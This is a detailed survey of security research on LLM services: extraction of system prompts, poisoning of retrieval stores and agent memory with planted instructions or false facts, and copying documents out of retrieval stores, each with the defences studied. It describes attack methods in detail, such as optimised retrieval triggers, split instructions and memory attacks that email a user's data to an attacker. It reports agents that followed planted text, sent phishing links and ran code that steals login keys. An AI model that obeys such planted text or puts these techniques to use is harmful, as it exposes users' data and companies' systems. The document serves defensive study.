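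The agent had 20 attempts at each of 41 commercial models and reached the researchers' threshold for success on every one. The formula probably had little to do with most of these successes, since 33 of the models met the threshold after a single request to reflect on their guidelines. The other eight, mainly OpenAI's GPT models, needed a longer conversation. The agent also didn't follow the formula strictly. The formula gives untried strategies an unlimited bonus, so the agent should have used a different one of the 28 strategies on each attempt. It repeated some, presumably because it also reasoned about each target in words.

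In a test on Claude Sonnet 4, scored by similarity to a known prompt, an agent that simply asked for the prompt scored 0.80 however many attempts it had. The full system, which varied its strategies, scored 0.76 with three attempts, 0.87 with five and 0.89 with ten. Persistence with varied strategies therefore helped, but simply asking recovered much of the content.

### What the success score measures

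For most of the 41 models, the researchers had no true prompt to compare with, so they measured how closely the extracted texts agreed with each other. They converted each text into an embedding and calculated two cosine similarities, one between repeated uses of the same strategy and one between different strategies. They averaged the two into a consistency score and counted 0.7 or more as success. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the share of models that pass to 73.2%, and at 0.85 only 46.3% pass.

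A deeper problem is that replies can be consistent even when they are made up. Most chatbots, when asked about their guidelines, will give an answer about trying to be helpful, honest and harmless and declining illegal requests. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their method with two such replies, which score 0.891. They classify 68% of the extractions as containing only a basic identity and generic guidelines of this sort, and 2% as containing actual prompt text.

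Some models may also have had no system prompt to extract. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through an API, or programming interface. Developers who use an API normally supply the system prompt themselves. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company's apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation and that updates to it do not apply to the API. The "extracted prompt" of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.874, may therefore be the model's description of habits it learned in training.

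The models' mistakes about themselves strengthen this doubt. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong developer. Step3, made by the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer depending on the strategy, yet its consistency score was 0.770 and it counted as a success. The agent ended an 11-turn conversation with GPT-5.2-Codex by requesting a fictional template, which the researchers took to mirror the real prompt.

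Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consistency measures agreement rather than accuracy. They defend using it because it has a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt. But they could calculate this correlation only where a true prompt existed, so it is not evidence of how the consistency score behaves when a model has no prompt and makes one up.

Comparisons with known text are much better evidence. Other people had recovered the prompts of Claude Code's subagents by decompiling the software, and the agent's version of one of them had a similarity of 0.94 to theirs. Both versions contained the same ban on creating, modifying or deleting files. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the similarity was 0.89 to a prompt published by its developer, xAI. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are open source, so their prompts can also be checked, and the agent scored 0.872 on the first and 0.671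 on the second. These cases establish that extraction works against real products, with uneven accuracy, but not that all 41 models tested had a secret prompt that was extracted.

### Why two tests of the same defence disagree

The obvious defence is to instruct the model not to reveal its prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four leading models with known prompts and measured the similarity between the prompt and what the agent extracted. The instruction reduced average similarity by 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676, but made extraction slightly more accurate on Claude Opus 4.5. A much longer instruction, which described all 28 strategies and told the model to refuse if it recognized one, reduced the average to 0.587, 18.4% below the average with no instruction.

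*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) seemed to find a far larger effect from telling a model not to disclose its prompt. The attack, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of what system prompts usually contain, such as a role, a list of tools and a set of steps, and fills it in section by section. After each reply, a model compares the result with the template and suggests what to ask next. Against GPT-4o, the attack recovered 49.9% of a prompt's key terms without a defence and 14.6% when the prompt included an instruction not to disclose it, a reduction of 71%.

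Much of the gap between the two papers' results comes from what they measured. Li and colleagues also report similarity between whole texts, the kind of measure Zheng and colleagues used, and by that measure the defence reduced their attack's score by 11%, from 81.4 to 72.6. If an assistant withholds details but reveals its general purpose, the attack will lose most of its key-term score but little of its similarity score. The prompts in Zheng and colleagues' test exaggerate this effect because they consisted largely of generic principles. A model's answer could score as highly similar to such a prompt if the model described itself in the usual terms, without disclosing anything.

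The attackers also differed. ExtraHerO revises its questions, but Li and colleagues did not design it to get past a defence and say they did not expect it to remain very effective against one. The agent in *Just Ask* changes strategy when a model refuses. An adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the particular defence, is the fairer test of whether a secret is safe from someone who wants it. The instruction is worth including because it stops casual attempts, but neither result supports relying on it.

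Older measures can be more misleading. Many papers use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Li and colleagues describe a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarize upcoming meetings. A false version that tells the agent to refuse these tasks scores 84 out of 100, while a correct paraphrase scores 27. Comparing defences therefore requires checking whether "leakage" means copied words, recovered rules or a general likeness.

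### Suffixes, filters and substitute prompts

A developer can look for a better protective instruction by automated search, just as an attacker can look for a better question. Jawad and Brunel add a suffix S to the system prompt P and search for the one that solves

minimize L(P ⊕ S), subject to U(P ⊕ S) ≥ 0.9

where ⊕ means joining the texts. L measures leakage under 50 attacks and gives most weight to the worst. U compares the quality of answers to ordinary questions with and without the suffix, so the search cannot win by making the assistant refuse everything. A language model proposes five suffixes, sees how the best ones so far have scored, and proposes five more, for up to ten rounds. The method needs no access to the protected model's weights.

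Jawad and Brunel compared the result with three simpler defences: a short instruction not to reveal the prompt, a decoy prompt placed before the real one, and an output filter that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words from the prompt. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of attempts in which a judging model found a paraphrase of the whole prompt in the reply. The attacks are Raccoon's 59 templates, first in their original form and then with a request to answer in another language. Jawad and Brunel tested the instruction and the decoy only on the original templates.

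| Defence | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini, other language | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini, other language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42% | 35% | 59% | 59% |
| Instruction | 28% | – | 51% | – |
| Decoy prompt | 39% | – | 41% | – |
| Output filter | 18% | 32% | 3% | 48% |
| Optimized suffix | 8% | 9% | 5% | 6% |

The filter worked very well on GPT-4.1 Mini except when the attacker asked for a translation, which shares no five-word sequence with the original. The suffix remained effective in both conditions. But these figures are averages over attacks, and a 5% success rate across 59 templates means that about three still work against the average prompt. Jawad and Brunel kept the test attacks out of the search, which makes the result more credible, but they tested no adaptive attacks and left multi-turn conversations to future work.

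Rewording the confidentiality rule can also help. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite each prompt so that the rule covered partial and indirect disclosure and took priority over requests about format. Leakage through YAML fell from 60.9% to 4.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 95.7% to 63.0% on GPT-4.1 Mini.

Other defences keep the real prompt away from the attacker. PromptKeeper, as Nayan and colleagues describe it, detects leakage from the statistical likelihood of a reply, then generates a new reply from a dummy prompt. ProxyPrompt replaces the real prompt with a set of numbers, optimized so that the model behaves as before on ordinary requests but has nothing meaningful to repeat. SysVec encodes the instructions as vectors inside the model. A company that accesses a model through an API usually cannot use ProxyPrompt or SysVec, because both need access to the model's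 internals. None of these methods can hide the behaviour that the prompt is meant to produce.

AdvGuard, a system built by Nayan and colleagues, looks for patterns across a user's messages. It links each message to the most similar earlier one, and a small neural network then examines any cluster that looks unusually repetitive. They tested the protected models against PLeak and LeakAgent, letting both attacks adapt to the results. The attacks recovered an exact match of the system prompt in at most 1% of cases and a matching fragment in at most 9%. The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was at most 3.4%, which could still annoy many customers of a busy service. AdvGuard is also designed only for attacks that take place within one session, so it doesn't cover an attacker who spreads questions over several accounts.

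A system prompt can leak through the software around a model even if the model never discloses it. In July 2026 OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026) recorded a flaw in Open WebUI, a program for running chat assistants. When an ordinary user logged in, the server sent the browser a list of available models that included the system prompts administrators had written for them.

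### Whether disclosure does harm

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as secret or rely on it for security. In its view, if a user extracts a database password from the prompt, the developer's mistake was storing the password there rather than failing to hide the prompt. Listing in the prompt which users may see which records is also a mistake, because it leaves a language model to decide who gets access. OWASP recommends moving credentials to systems that the model cannot read directly, and enforcing permissions in software that always gives the same answer for the same request. It adds that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the assistant, without seeing the wording.

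OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and warns that knowing the limit could help an attacker exceed it. That would be true only if the chatbot enforced the limit. If the bank's payment system rejects larger transfers, the bank doesn't need to keep the limit secret.

The argument is convincing for passwords and permissions but less complete for information that is sensitive in itself. If the example company's prompt forbids the assistant to discuss a planned takeover of a named competitor, reading the rule reveals the takeover. Better access control would not undo that disclosure, so the name has to stay out of the prompt. OWASP has since widened the category, replacing system prompt leakage with "Hidden Context Exposure" in its new list, as the internet security company Akamai notes. The list came out on 4 August 2026,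 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

Some researchers regard the prompt itself as worth protecting. Jawad and Brunel call it the "secret sauce" that distinguishes a specialized product from the general model underneath, and they point to online marketplaces where people sell prompts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, likewise describe carefully engineered prompts as significant commercial assets. A start-up whose product is little more than a long prompt and a rented model has an obvious reason to protect that prompt. But a prompt is hard to keep secret when every customer can question the model that uses it, and a business that also depends on its own data or software has less to lose if the prompt leaks.

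Another argument for secrecy is that a prompt can help attackers plan further attacks. Zheng and colleagues call extraction the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack, because the text can reveal which tools an assistant has and which exceptions its safety rules allow. Li and colleagues tried to measure the benefit to attackers by injecting an instruction to print a set phrase. The injection succeeded in 13.3% of cases without an extracted prompt and in 76.7% with one extracted by ExtraHerO.

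This comparison overstates the value of the extracted text, because the wording of the injection also changed. The first version bluntly ordered the assistant to ignore earlier instructions, while the second presented the phrase as an acknowledgement that the assistant had received the text that followed. When Li and colleagues used the second wording with prompts from an older extraction method, which had recovered only 0.3% of the key terms, the injection succeeded in 40.7% of cases. With prompts from another method, which had recovered 10.4% of the key terms, it succeeded in 70.7%. Knowing the rough content of the prompt may well help an attacker, but a proper test would use the same injection wording with an unrelated prompt.

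### Published system prompts

Some AI companies publish their system prompts. xAI has put Grok's on GitHub. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude chat apps in August 2024, and Willison (2024) welcomed them as documentation that the providers had never written. Users could see, for example, which behaviour came from an instruction. Some people in the industry warned that criminals would benefit, though ITPro reported that publishing the prompts did not significantly increase the threat.

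For current models, Anthropic publishes the version of the core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions for other chats. Its experience shows that a widely used assistant can operate with a large part of its instructions public, provided that its security does not depend on hiding them. Because the disclosure is partial, it does not settle whether full publication is safe, especially for a company whose prompt describes private tools and internal procedures.

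## How planted text reaches the model through retrieval

Planted text has no effect until it reaches the context window. In a system that uses retrieval, the search must select the attacker's passage from everything in the store, and the model must then act on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

Many studies of indirect injection measure what a model does with planted text, but not how often the text would be retrieved. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that a company might use to look for suppliers on the web. To simplify the test, they pointed its search straight at their own malicious page. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes other shortcuts, such as putting the attack in the latest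 email and having the user ask about the latest email.

### Who can write to the store

The example company's assistant searches internal documents and incoming email, so anyone who knows an employee's email address can add text to what it searches. If the company also indexes support tickets, any customer who files one can add text too. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, shared documents, code repositories and transcripts as other ways in for an outsider's text. Zou and colleagues include employees with legitimate access and Wikipedia editors among those who could plant text, and cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Several published attacks on commercial assistants began with an ordinary email.

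### When the search selects the attacker's passage

Suppose the assistant places the three highest-scoring passages in the context window, and an employee asks how much parental leave she can take. The store holds four passages from the company and a supplier's email that contains a planted instruction. These similarity scores are invented for illustration:

| Passage | Similarity to the question |
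|---|---:|
| Handbook: length of parental leave | 0.82 |
| Handbook: pay during parental leave | 0.74 |
| Form for requesting leave | 0.61 |
| Handbook: annual holiday | 0.55 |
| Supplier's email about an invoice | 0.18 |

The email comes last, so the model never receives it. To be retrieved, it has to score above 0.61, the third-highest score among the company's own passages. The supplier sends a new version that opens with a few sentences about parental leave and keeps the instruction underneath. The embedding represents the whole passage, so the new opening brings the email's embedding closer to the question's. If the score rises to 0.68, the email takes third place and the request form drops out.

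In general, when the software retrieves K passages, it includes a planted passage p if sim(q, p) > s_K, where s_K is the K-th highest score among the genuine passages. This threshold varies with the question. If the handbook had one more passage on parental leave that scored 0.70, the software would not retrieve the rewritten email. If the employee asked about something the company had no documents on, the genuine passages might all score below 0.15, and the software would retrieve even a plain email that scored 0.18.

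The attacker also has to guess what people will ask, though a rough guess may be enough. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five planted passages per query and a hybrid search, which combines keyword matching with a comparison of meaning. The attacker knew two randomly chosen terms from each of 162 long scientific queries, about a fifth of each query's significant words. At least one planted passage reached the top ten results for 39.5% of the queries, and for 89.5% when the attacker knew four terms.

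### False answers without an instruction

Planted text can change an assistant's output when it is retrieved, even if it contains no instruction. In Zou and colleagues' attack, each planted text was the target question followed by a short passage stating a false answer, for example that Tim Cook had become chief executive of OpenAI. They added five such texts per question to a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. A system built on Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97 of the 100 questions.

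Their comparisons show that both conditions matter. When the planted text contained only a copy of the question, the search always returned it, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time. When the planted text contained only the false passage, the search returned 48% of the planted texts and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later presented attacks that need only one planted text per question.

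This is false information rather than prompt injection, so a filter that looks for instructions would find nothing wrong with these passages.

### Planted instructions in complete systems

An instruction has a harder time in the ranking than a false answer, because it usually has little to do with the user's question. Chang and colleagues therefore built their planted text from two parts. A short trigger fragment raises the similarity score, and an attack fragment carries the instruction. For a question q, an attack fragment a and an embedding model E, they look for a trigger x that makes

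sim(E(q), E(x ‖ a))

as large as possible, where ‖ means joining the texts. Their program samples random token sequences, scores them with the embedding model, and samples again from a distribution shifted towards the best ones. The attacker needs a target question and ordinary paid access to the embedding model, but doesn't need to know what else is in the store. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, a trigger cost about $0.21.

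They tested this on 11 public collections of up to 8.8 million documents, with a single planted document for each question. The attack fragment alone never reached the top five. Adding a trigger of five to ten tokens got it there almost every time on seven of the collections, while on harder collections it took about 15 tokens to reach success rates that were typically above 80%. Competition from genuine documents affected the results, as in the parental leave example, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. On the MS MARCO collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded.

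Chang and colleagues then tested complete systems. In simple RAG systems built on 11 open-weight models, one planted document was usually enough to make the model answer "Yes" to whatever the user had asked. They tested agents on the mailbox of an employee of the collapsed energy company Enron, using ten typical questions and one planted email for each. The table compares the attack success rate, here the share of runs in which the attacker's goal was met, when they put the instruction directly into the context and when the agent had to retrieve it. The retrieved emails contained a trigger, a copy of the question and the instruction.

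| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, retrieved | GPT-4o mini, direct | GPT-4o mini, retrieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Give a fixed answer | 4% | 16% | 0% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an email | 77% | 84% | 87% | 74% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 100% | 98% | 44% | 84% |
| Run code that steals login keys | 2% | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| The same, with several agents | 58% | 80% | 54% | 36% |

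The search returned the planted email in at least 98% of these runs, so success varied widely because of how the models handled the email. GPT-4o almost never ran the malicious code when it worked alone but did so in 80% of runs in a team of agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted a request from another agent because it never received the email or the user's question. The direct tests sometimes overestimated the attack's success and sometimes underestimated it. Both models are old, and with ten questions run five times each, the smaller differences may be noise.

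The optimized trigger mattered less in the mailbox than in the public collections. Copying the user's question into the email put that email in the top five every time for all the goals except the phishing link in an email, where the rate was only 56% with GPT-4o. Triggers transfer poorly between some embedding models. One tuned on a small Qwen model reached the top five for only 10% of questions when the system used OpenAI's embedding model. An attacker who relies on a trigger therefore needs a good guess about which embedding model the target uses.

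### Instructions split across several documents

An attacker can split an instruction across separate pieces of text. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each instruction into two incomplete fragments and added a cue telling the agent to find and combine them. One fragment might mention a confidential report and the other an outside recipient. They buried the fragments in long stretches of harmless filler text, then used a program to revise the fragments and the cue based on the agent's responses. The program could run the agent up to 129 times for each attack, so the results apply to an attacker who can test attacks repeatedly on a copy of the target.

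Lee and colleagues tested seven models in email, GitHub and Slack environments, with 81 combinations of user task and attack goal for each model. With 8,000 tokens of filler, a search using split instructions achieved the attack goal in 61.4% of combinations on average, ranging from 8.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 91.4% for Gemma 4. The same kind of search with complete instructions and no filler achieved 32.8%, and split instructions without a search achieved 5.1%. On Ministral 3, an older search method with complete instructions did better than splitting.

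On four of the models, split instructions succeeded in 75.3% of combinations with the filler and in none without it. The experiment doesn't show why the filler was necessary. The cue alone never worked, but the cue with one fragment worked in up to 29.3% of the cases where the full attack had succeeded, so some of the fragments were more complete than intended.

When the fragments arrived in separate tool outputs, the average was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. This is a problem for any filter that checks one document at a time. But the fragments in the experiment did not have to rank high enough in a search to be retrieved. In the example company's store, software would cut a long document into passages, and each fragment and the cue would have to meet the retrieval condition separately.

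### Planted text in memory

An assistant's memory is another retrieval store, and the assistant's own software writes to it. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack in which planted text stays in memory until the user mentions valuable information. The attacker sends an email containing the text, and the software saves it to memory when the user asks the assistant to read the inbox. Weeks later, the user might mention an income figure while asking about tax. The software then retrieves the stored text, and the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker.

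Das and colleagues tested four memory designs in a simulated email assistant. A program refined the attack emails on training cases, and the researchers measured success on new ones. They counted an attack as successful only if all the personal details in the user's message reached the attacker. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded in 80 to 100% of runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory design, and in 15 to 85% on GPT-5 Mini. On Gemini, the rate did not decline steadily as the number of sessions grew. Emails tuned on GPT-5 Mini also worked on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of runs when the memory stored passages of past conversations, but in none when a separate model condensed the conversations into facts.

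Memory also gives planted text more authority. Das and colleagues point out that software typically inserts memories into the system prompt of later sessions, so text that arrived under the tool role later carries the system prompt's authority.

Instead of an order, the stored text can be a false statement about the user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. Pulipaka and colleagues used documents to plant such memories and measured separately whether the assistant stored them, retrieved them and acted on them. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 intended to influence an agent's actions. Once the software had retrieved a false memory, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

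Deleting the original entry may not end the attack. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, distinguish persistence, where the software keeps retrieving the original entry, from propagation, where the agent writes the planted text into new entries during later activity. They tested five memory systems over sequences of up to 60 tasks and found all of them susceptible, though to very different degrees.

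### Controlling who may write

A company has the most control over document stores whose authors it knows. If only the personnel department can edit the handbook, and the assistant answers questions about leave from the handbook alone, text planted in a supplier's email can't be retrieved for those questions. This restriction doesn't help when a user asks about the morning's email, because the user wants outside text. It also fails if an authorized editor pastes in a paragraph from a malicious web page, or if the attacker is an employee.

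Das and colleagues measured how much performance an assistant loses when such restrictions are applied to its memory. The table shows their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that stores passages of past conversations. The last column shows average success across seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Restriction on memory | Attack success rate (share of runs) | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
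| None | 85% | 99% |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing from sessions that read email | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Label entries by source and block sending | 0% | 71% |

Storing only the user's messages cut success at recalling the assistant's earlier suggestions from 95% to 25%, although it appears to offer the best tradeoff on average. The length limit often separates a planted instruction from the words that would get it retrieved, but attackers can avoid this by writing shorter instructions.

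### Source labels

The defense in the last row of the table uses labels that software enforces. Every memory written after the assistant has read email gets an "untrusted" label, and retrieving that memory makes the whole session untrusted. The software then blocks all outgoing email. This stopped every attack, but it also prevented the assistant from replying to a message it had just read.

A system can show the labels to the model and let it decide how to treat each passage, but this is a weaker use of them because a passage's style may outweigh its label, as style outweighed role tags in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Software can do more with the labels, for example by excluding outside email from a search for company policy.

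Labels also have to stay with text when it is copied. If the assistant summarizes a supplier's email and saves the summary as a note by the user, the supplier's content is then attributed to the user. Das and colleagues' guarantee does not cover an agent that moves untrusted content into an entry without the label.

### Filtering and ranking

Before indexing a document, software can remove text that human readers can't see. That would have stopped Rall and colleagues' attack, which used white letters on a white background, but not an instruction in plain view. Software can also run a detector for injected text, or reject documents with high perplexity, meaning wording to which a language model assigns low probability. Chang and colleagues' triggers raised perplexity, but repeating the planted text brought it below that of genuine documents, and the attack still worked.

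Sung and colleagues tested a different filter, which ran after the search and dropped any passage containing at least 95% of the question's significant words, weighted by rarity. It removed every planted passage that copied the whole question, but it also made ordinary searches worse. Their ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.465 to 0.440 on a collection of scientific abstracts and from 0.267 to 0.134 on a medical collection. The medical drop probably occurred because the questions there averaged fewer than three significant words and many genuine documents contained them all. When an attacker used only four of the question's terms, a filter strict enough to cut exposure to 5.3% on the scientific collection left ordinary searches nearly useless, with a ranking quality of 0.082.

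Changing the search itself is less burdensome. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that combining keyword and embedding search blocked all of its attacks that used a pair of optimized documents. Chang and colleagues did not test their triggers against such a hybrid. But keyword search ranks a passage higher for repeating the question's words, which helps cruder attacks. In Sung and colleagues' tests on the scientific collection, a single planted passage containing the whole query appeared in the top ten hybrid search results every time.

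Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and sorts the candidates again. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), hybrid search with a reranker still let the planted passage into the top ten for 67.3% of questions, and 41.5% of attacks succeeded. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), Yang, Liang and colleagues got better results with a reranker trained on ordinary documents from the same field. They also appended the question to every candidate, so that an attacker gained no advantage by copying the question into the planted passage. With Llama 3 8B, the success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8% for Zou and colleagues' attack, and from 67.2% to 2.4% for planted instructions.

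Yang and colleagues then designed an attack against the reranker. They used fluent, authoritative passages with about 1% of the characters altered to raise the reranker's score, and the success rate returned to 72.2%. Those passages carried false answers, and the researchers did not try the same method with planted instructions, so the 2.4% comes only from attacks that were not adapted to the reranker.

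## How a user can extract documents from the retrieval store

A user who can only ask questions may still be able to copy documents out of the retrieval store by getting the model to repeat the passages that the software retrieves. The user can read text the company wanted the assistant to use but not reveal. This is a direct prompt injection, like extracting a system prompt, but a store holds much more text, and each new question can expose a different part of it.

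A curious employee may want a single document, such as the salary list, while a competitor may want the whole collection. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge bases are expensive to build. Cyc, a large database of general knowledge, cost $120 million. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that includes details from a patient's file when it answers a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy.

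### The two steps and how researchers measure them

The attacker has to get the system to retrieve varied passages and then get the model to repeat them. In most attacks, each message therefore combines text on some topic, which determines what the search returns, with an instruction to reproduce the results. The topic changes between messages because repeating it would return the same passages.

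Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measure the two steps separately. If the attacker sends N messages and the software retrieves k passages for each, the attacker can obtain at most kN different passages. Let R be the number of different passages retrieved and L the number that leak. Then

coverage = R / kN and leakage = L / kN.

The trigger rate is the share of messages that make the model leak at least one passage. Zhang and colleagues found that leakage is roughly coverage times trigger rate. If 200 messages each retrieve five passages, the search can return at most 1,000 different passages. If it returns 600 and half of the messages work, about 300 passages leak. The approximation works well because the models tended either to copy whole passages or to refuse.

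Researchers also need a rule for deciding whether a passage has leaked. To detect verbatim copying, Zhang and colleagues use a version of ROUGE-L, the word-sequence measure described earlier. They count a passage as leaked if more than half of its words appear in the answer in the same order. Semantic overlap, usually measured as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the passage, also detects paraphrases, but it can be high for an answer that only shares the passage's topic.

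Neither measure gives the share of the store recovered, which is the number of different passages obtained divided by the number in the store. The strongest result in *LeakDojo* was 88.3% leakage from a collection of Enron emails, which is about 880 of the 577,401 emails in the store, or 0.15%.

### Early tests

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen1.5. The retrieval store contained 1,165 Wikipedia articles written after the start of November 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The attack combined 230 questions from an older dataset with an instruction to copy the preceding text.

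Larger models generally copied the retrieved text more accurately. The ROUGE-L similarity between the output and the retrieved text was 80 out of 100 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 84 for the 13-billion version, 90 for the 70-billion version and 99 for the largest Qwen model. SOLAR, with 10.7 billion parameters, was an exception and scored only 46. Training to follow instructions had a much larger effect than size, raising the score by 66 points on average in the four models that the researchers tested with and without it.

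The researchers then attacked 25 customised GPTs, versions of ChatGPT to which their makers had uploaded files. As of March 2024, the simple attack failed on these. But they extracted the GPTs' system prompts, which described the file-search tool, and used that description to write a better attack. This attack obtained text from the files of all 25, using one message for 17 of them and two for the rest.

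With 100 queries, the attack recovered 41.7% of a 77,000-word Harry Potter book (about 32,000 words) from one GPT and 3.2% of a 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection (about 50,000 words) from another. It recovered more text from the Wikipedia collection, but the percentage was lower because the collection was 20 times as long as the book.

### More recent comparisons

*LeakDojo* updates these results by comparing six attacks, each with 200 messages, on newer models. Its updated version of the 2025 attack, GEN-PIDE, uses a language model to write the questions. Depending on the dataset, 77.5 to 99.5% of GEN-PIDE's messages triggered leaks from GPT-5.1. After two years of progress, models still did not refuse the request by default, though the tested systems had no defences against extraction and newer models have since appeared.

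The table shows leakage from the Enron emails for GEN-PIDE and two other attacks. Pirates of the RAG uses keywords from earlier answers to write new questions, and RAG-Thief writes continuations of passages it has already obtained.

| Model | GEN-PIDE | Pirates of the RAG | RAG-Thief |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.4% | 88.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 36.8% | 83.2% | 3.3% |
| o4-mini | 38.4% | 73.7% | 28.4% |
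| Qwen 3 8B | 35.4% | 70.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 43.9% | 46.2% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38.8% | 6.8% | 64.4% |

Pirates of the RAG had similar coverage on every model, between 75 and 89%, but its trigger rate was 100% on Gemini and only 12% on DeepSeek. DeepSeek still leaked heavily under RAG-Thief, which words its instruction differently, so a company that tests its assistant against one attack may learn little about the others. Across 13 models, Zhang and colleagues found a moderate correlation (r = 0.58) between the trigger rate and scores on a test of instruction following.

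Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) examined the retrieval step more closely in a second benchmark, *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, which compared six attacks on four datasets. DGEA had the best coverage, averaging 60.9%. It builds queries whose embeddings are far from those of the passages it has already obtained. Its coverage dropped sharply when the attacker's embedding model differed from the target's, which may explain why it covered only 5 to 17% in *LeakDojo*. Attacks that used a language model to write natural sentences covered about 25%, but didn't depend on knowing the embedding model.

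*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest shares of a whole store extracted. Its attacks on five systems, each with a store of 1,000 documents, recovered 68.5 to 96.9% of the documents with 1,000 or 2,000 queries. Recovering half of a store took between 208 and 997 queries. The stores were small, as were the models, which had at most 8 billion parameters. If a system returns five passages per query, copying a store of a million passages takes at least 200,000 queries.

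### Extraction through ordinary questions

An attacker can also extract information without asking the model to copy text. In IKEA, the attack described in *Silent Leaks*, the attacker starts from the store's general subject and asks questions that a normal user might ask. The attacker uses the answers to choose related topics not yet covered, and avoids topics on which the assistant had nothing to say. The attacker gets the facts in the answers but not the documents' original wording.

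Wang and colleagues used 256 questions to test IKEA on a store of medical conversations. By their measure, IKEA extracted 87% of the maximum number of different documents, compared with 19 to 41% for three attacks that demanded copies. The answers to IKEA's questions shared little wording with the documents (0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1) but were close in meaning (0.71). When the researchers added a defensive instruction and filters for suspicious questions, the three other attacks recovered nothing, but IKEA still scored 88%.

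IKEA's coverage was lower in the later 2026 benchmark by Zhisheng Qi and colleagues, averaging 24.5% across four datasets, three of which Wang and colleagues had also used. The stolen knowledge was also less complete than the coverage figures suggest. Wang and colleagues used 512 rounds of extraction to build a substitute store about Pokémon, and a system using it answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The original scored 92% in their separate test of its usefulness with the same defences. The copy was still useful, since rival attacks produced almost nothing under those conditions.

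These questions don't override any instruction, so this is not prompt injection in the strict sense. The user may be entitled to each answer, and only the number and spread of the questions are unusual, which makes the attack hard to detect. Wang and colleagues tested two detectors that caught nearly all messages from two of the older attacks. When set to wrongly flag 10% of normal use, the detectors caught only 24% and 11% of IKEA's messages.

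### Testing whether a document is in the store

The presence of a document in a store can itself be sensitive. For example, if a clinic's store contains a certain patient's record, that person has been treated there. A membership test checks whether a store contains a particular document. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), such tests work because a system tends to answer more accurately, and closer to the document's meaning, when it can retrieve the document. The attacker normally needs a copy of the document to run the test, so they learn only whether the store contains it.

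In *Riddle Me This!* (2025), Naseh, Peng and Suri used 30 natural questions per document, at a cost of less than two cents. Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, reduced the number to five by asking open questions that call for several details. A separate model checks whether the document supports each sentence of the answers. The score for a document D is

score(D) = (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − rᵢ)

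where n is the number of questions, eᵢ is 1 if the document supports at least one sentence of answer i, and rᵢ is 1 if that answer says the system doesn't know. Four supported answers and one admission of ignorance give (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. A score above a chosen threshold counts as evidence that the document is in the store.

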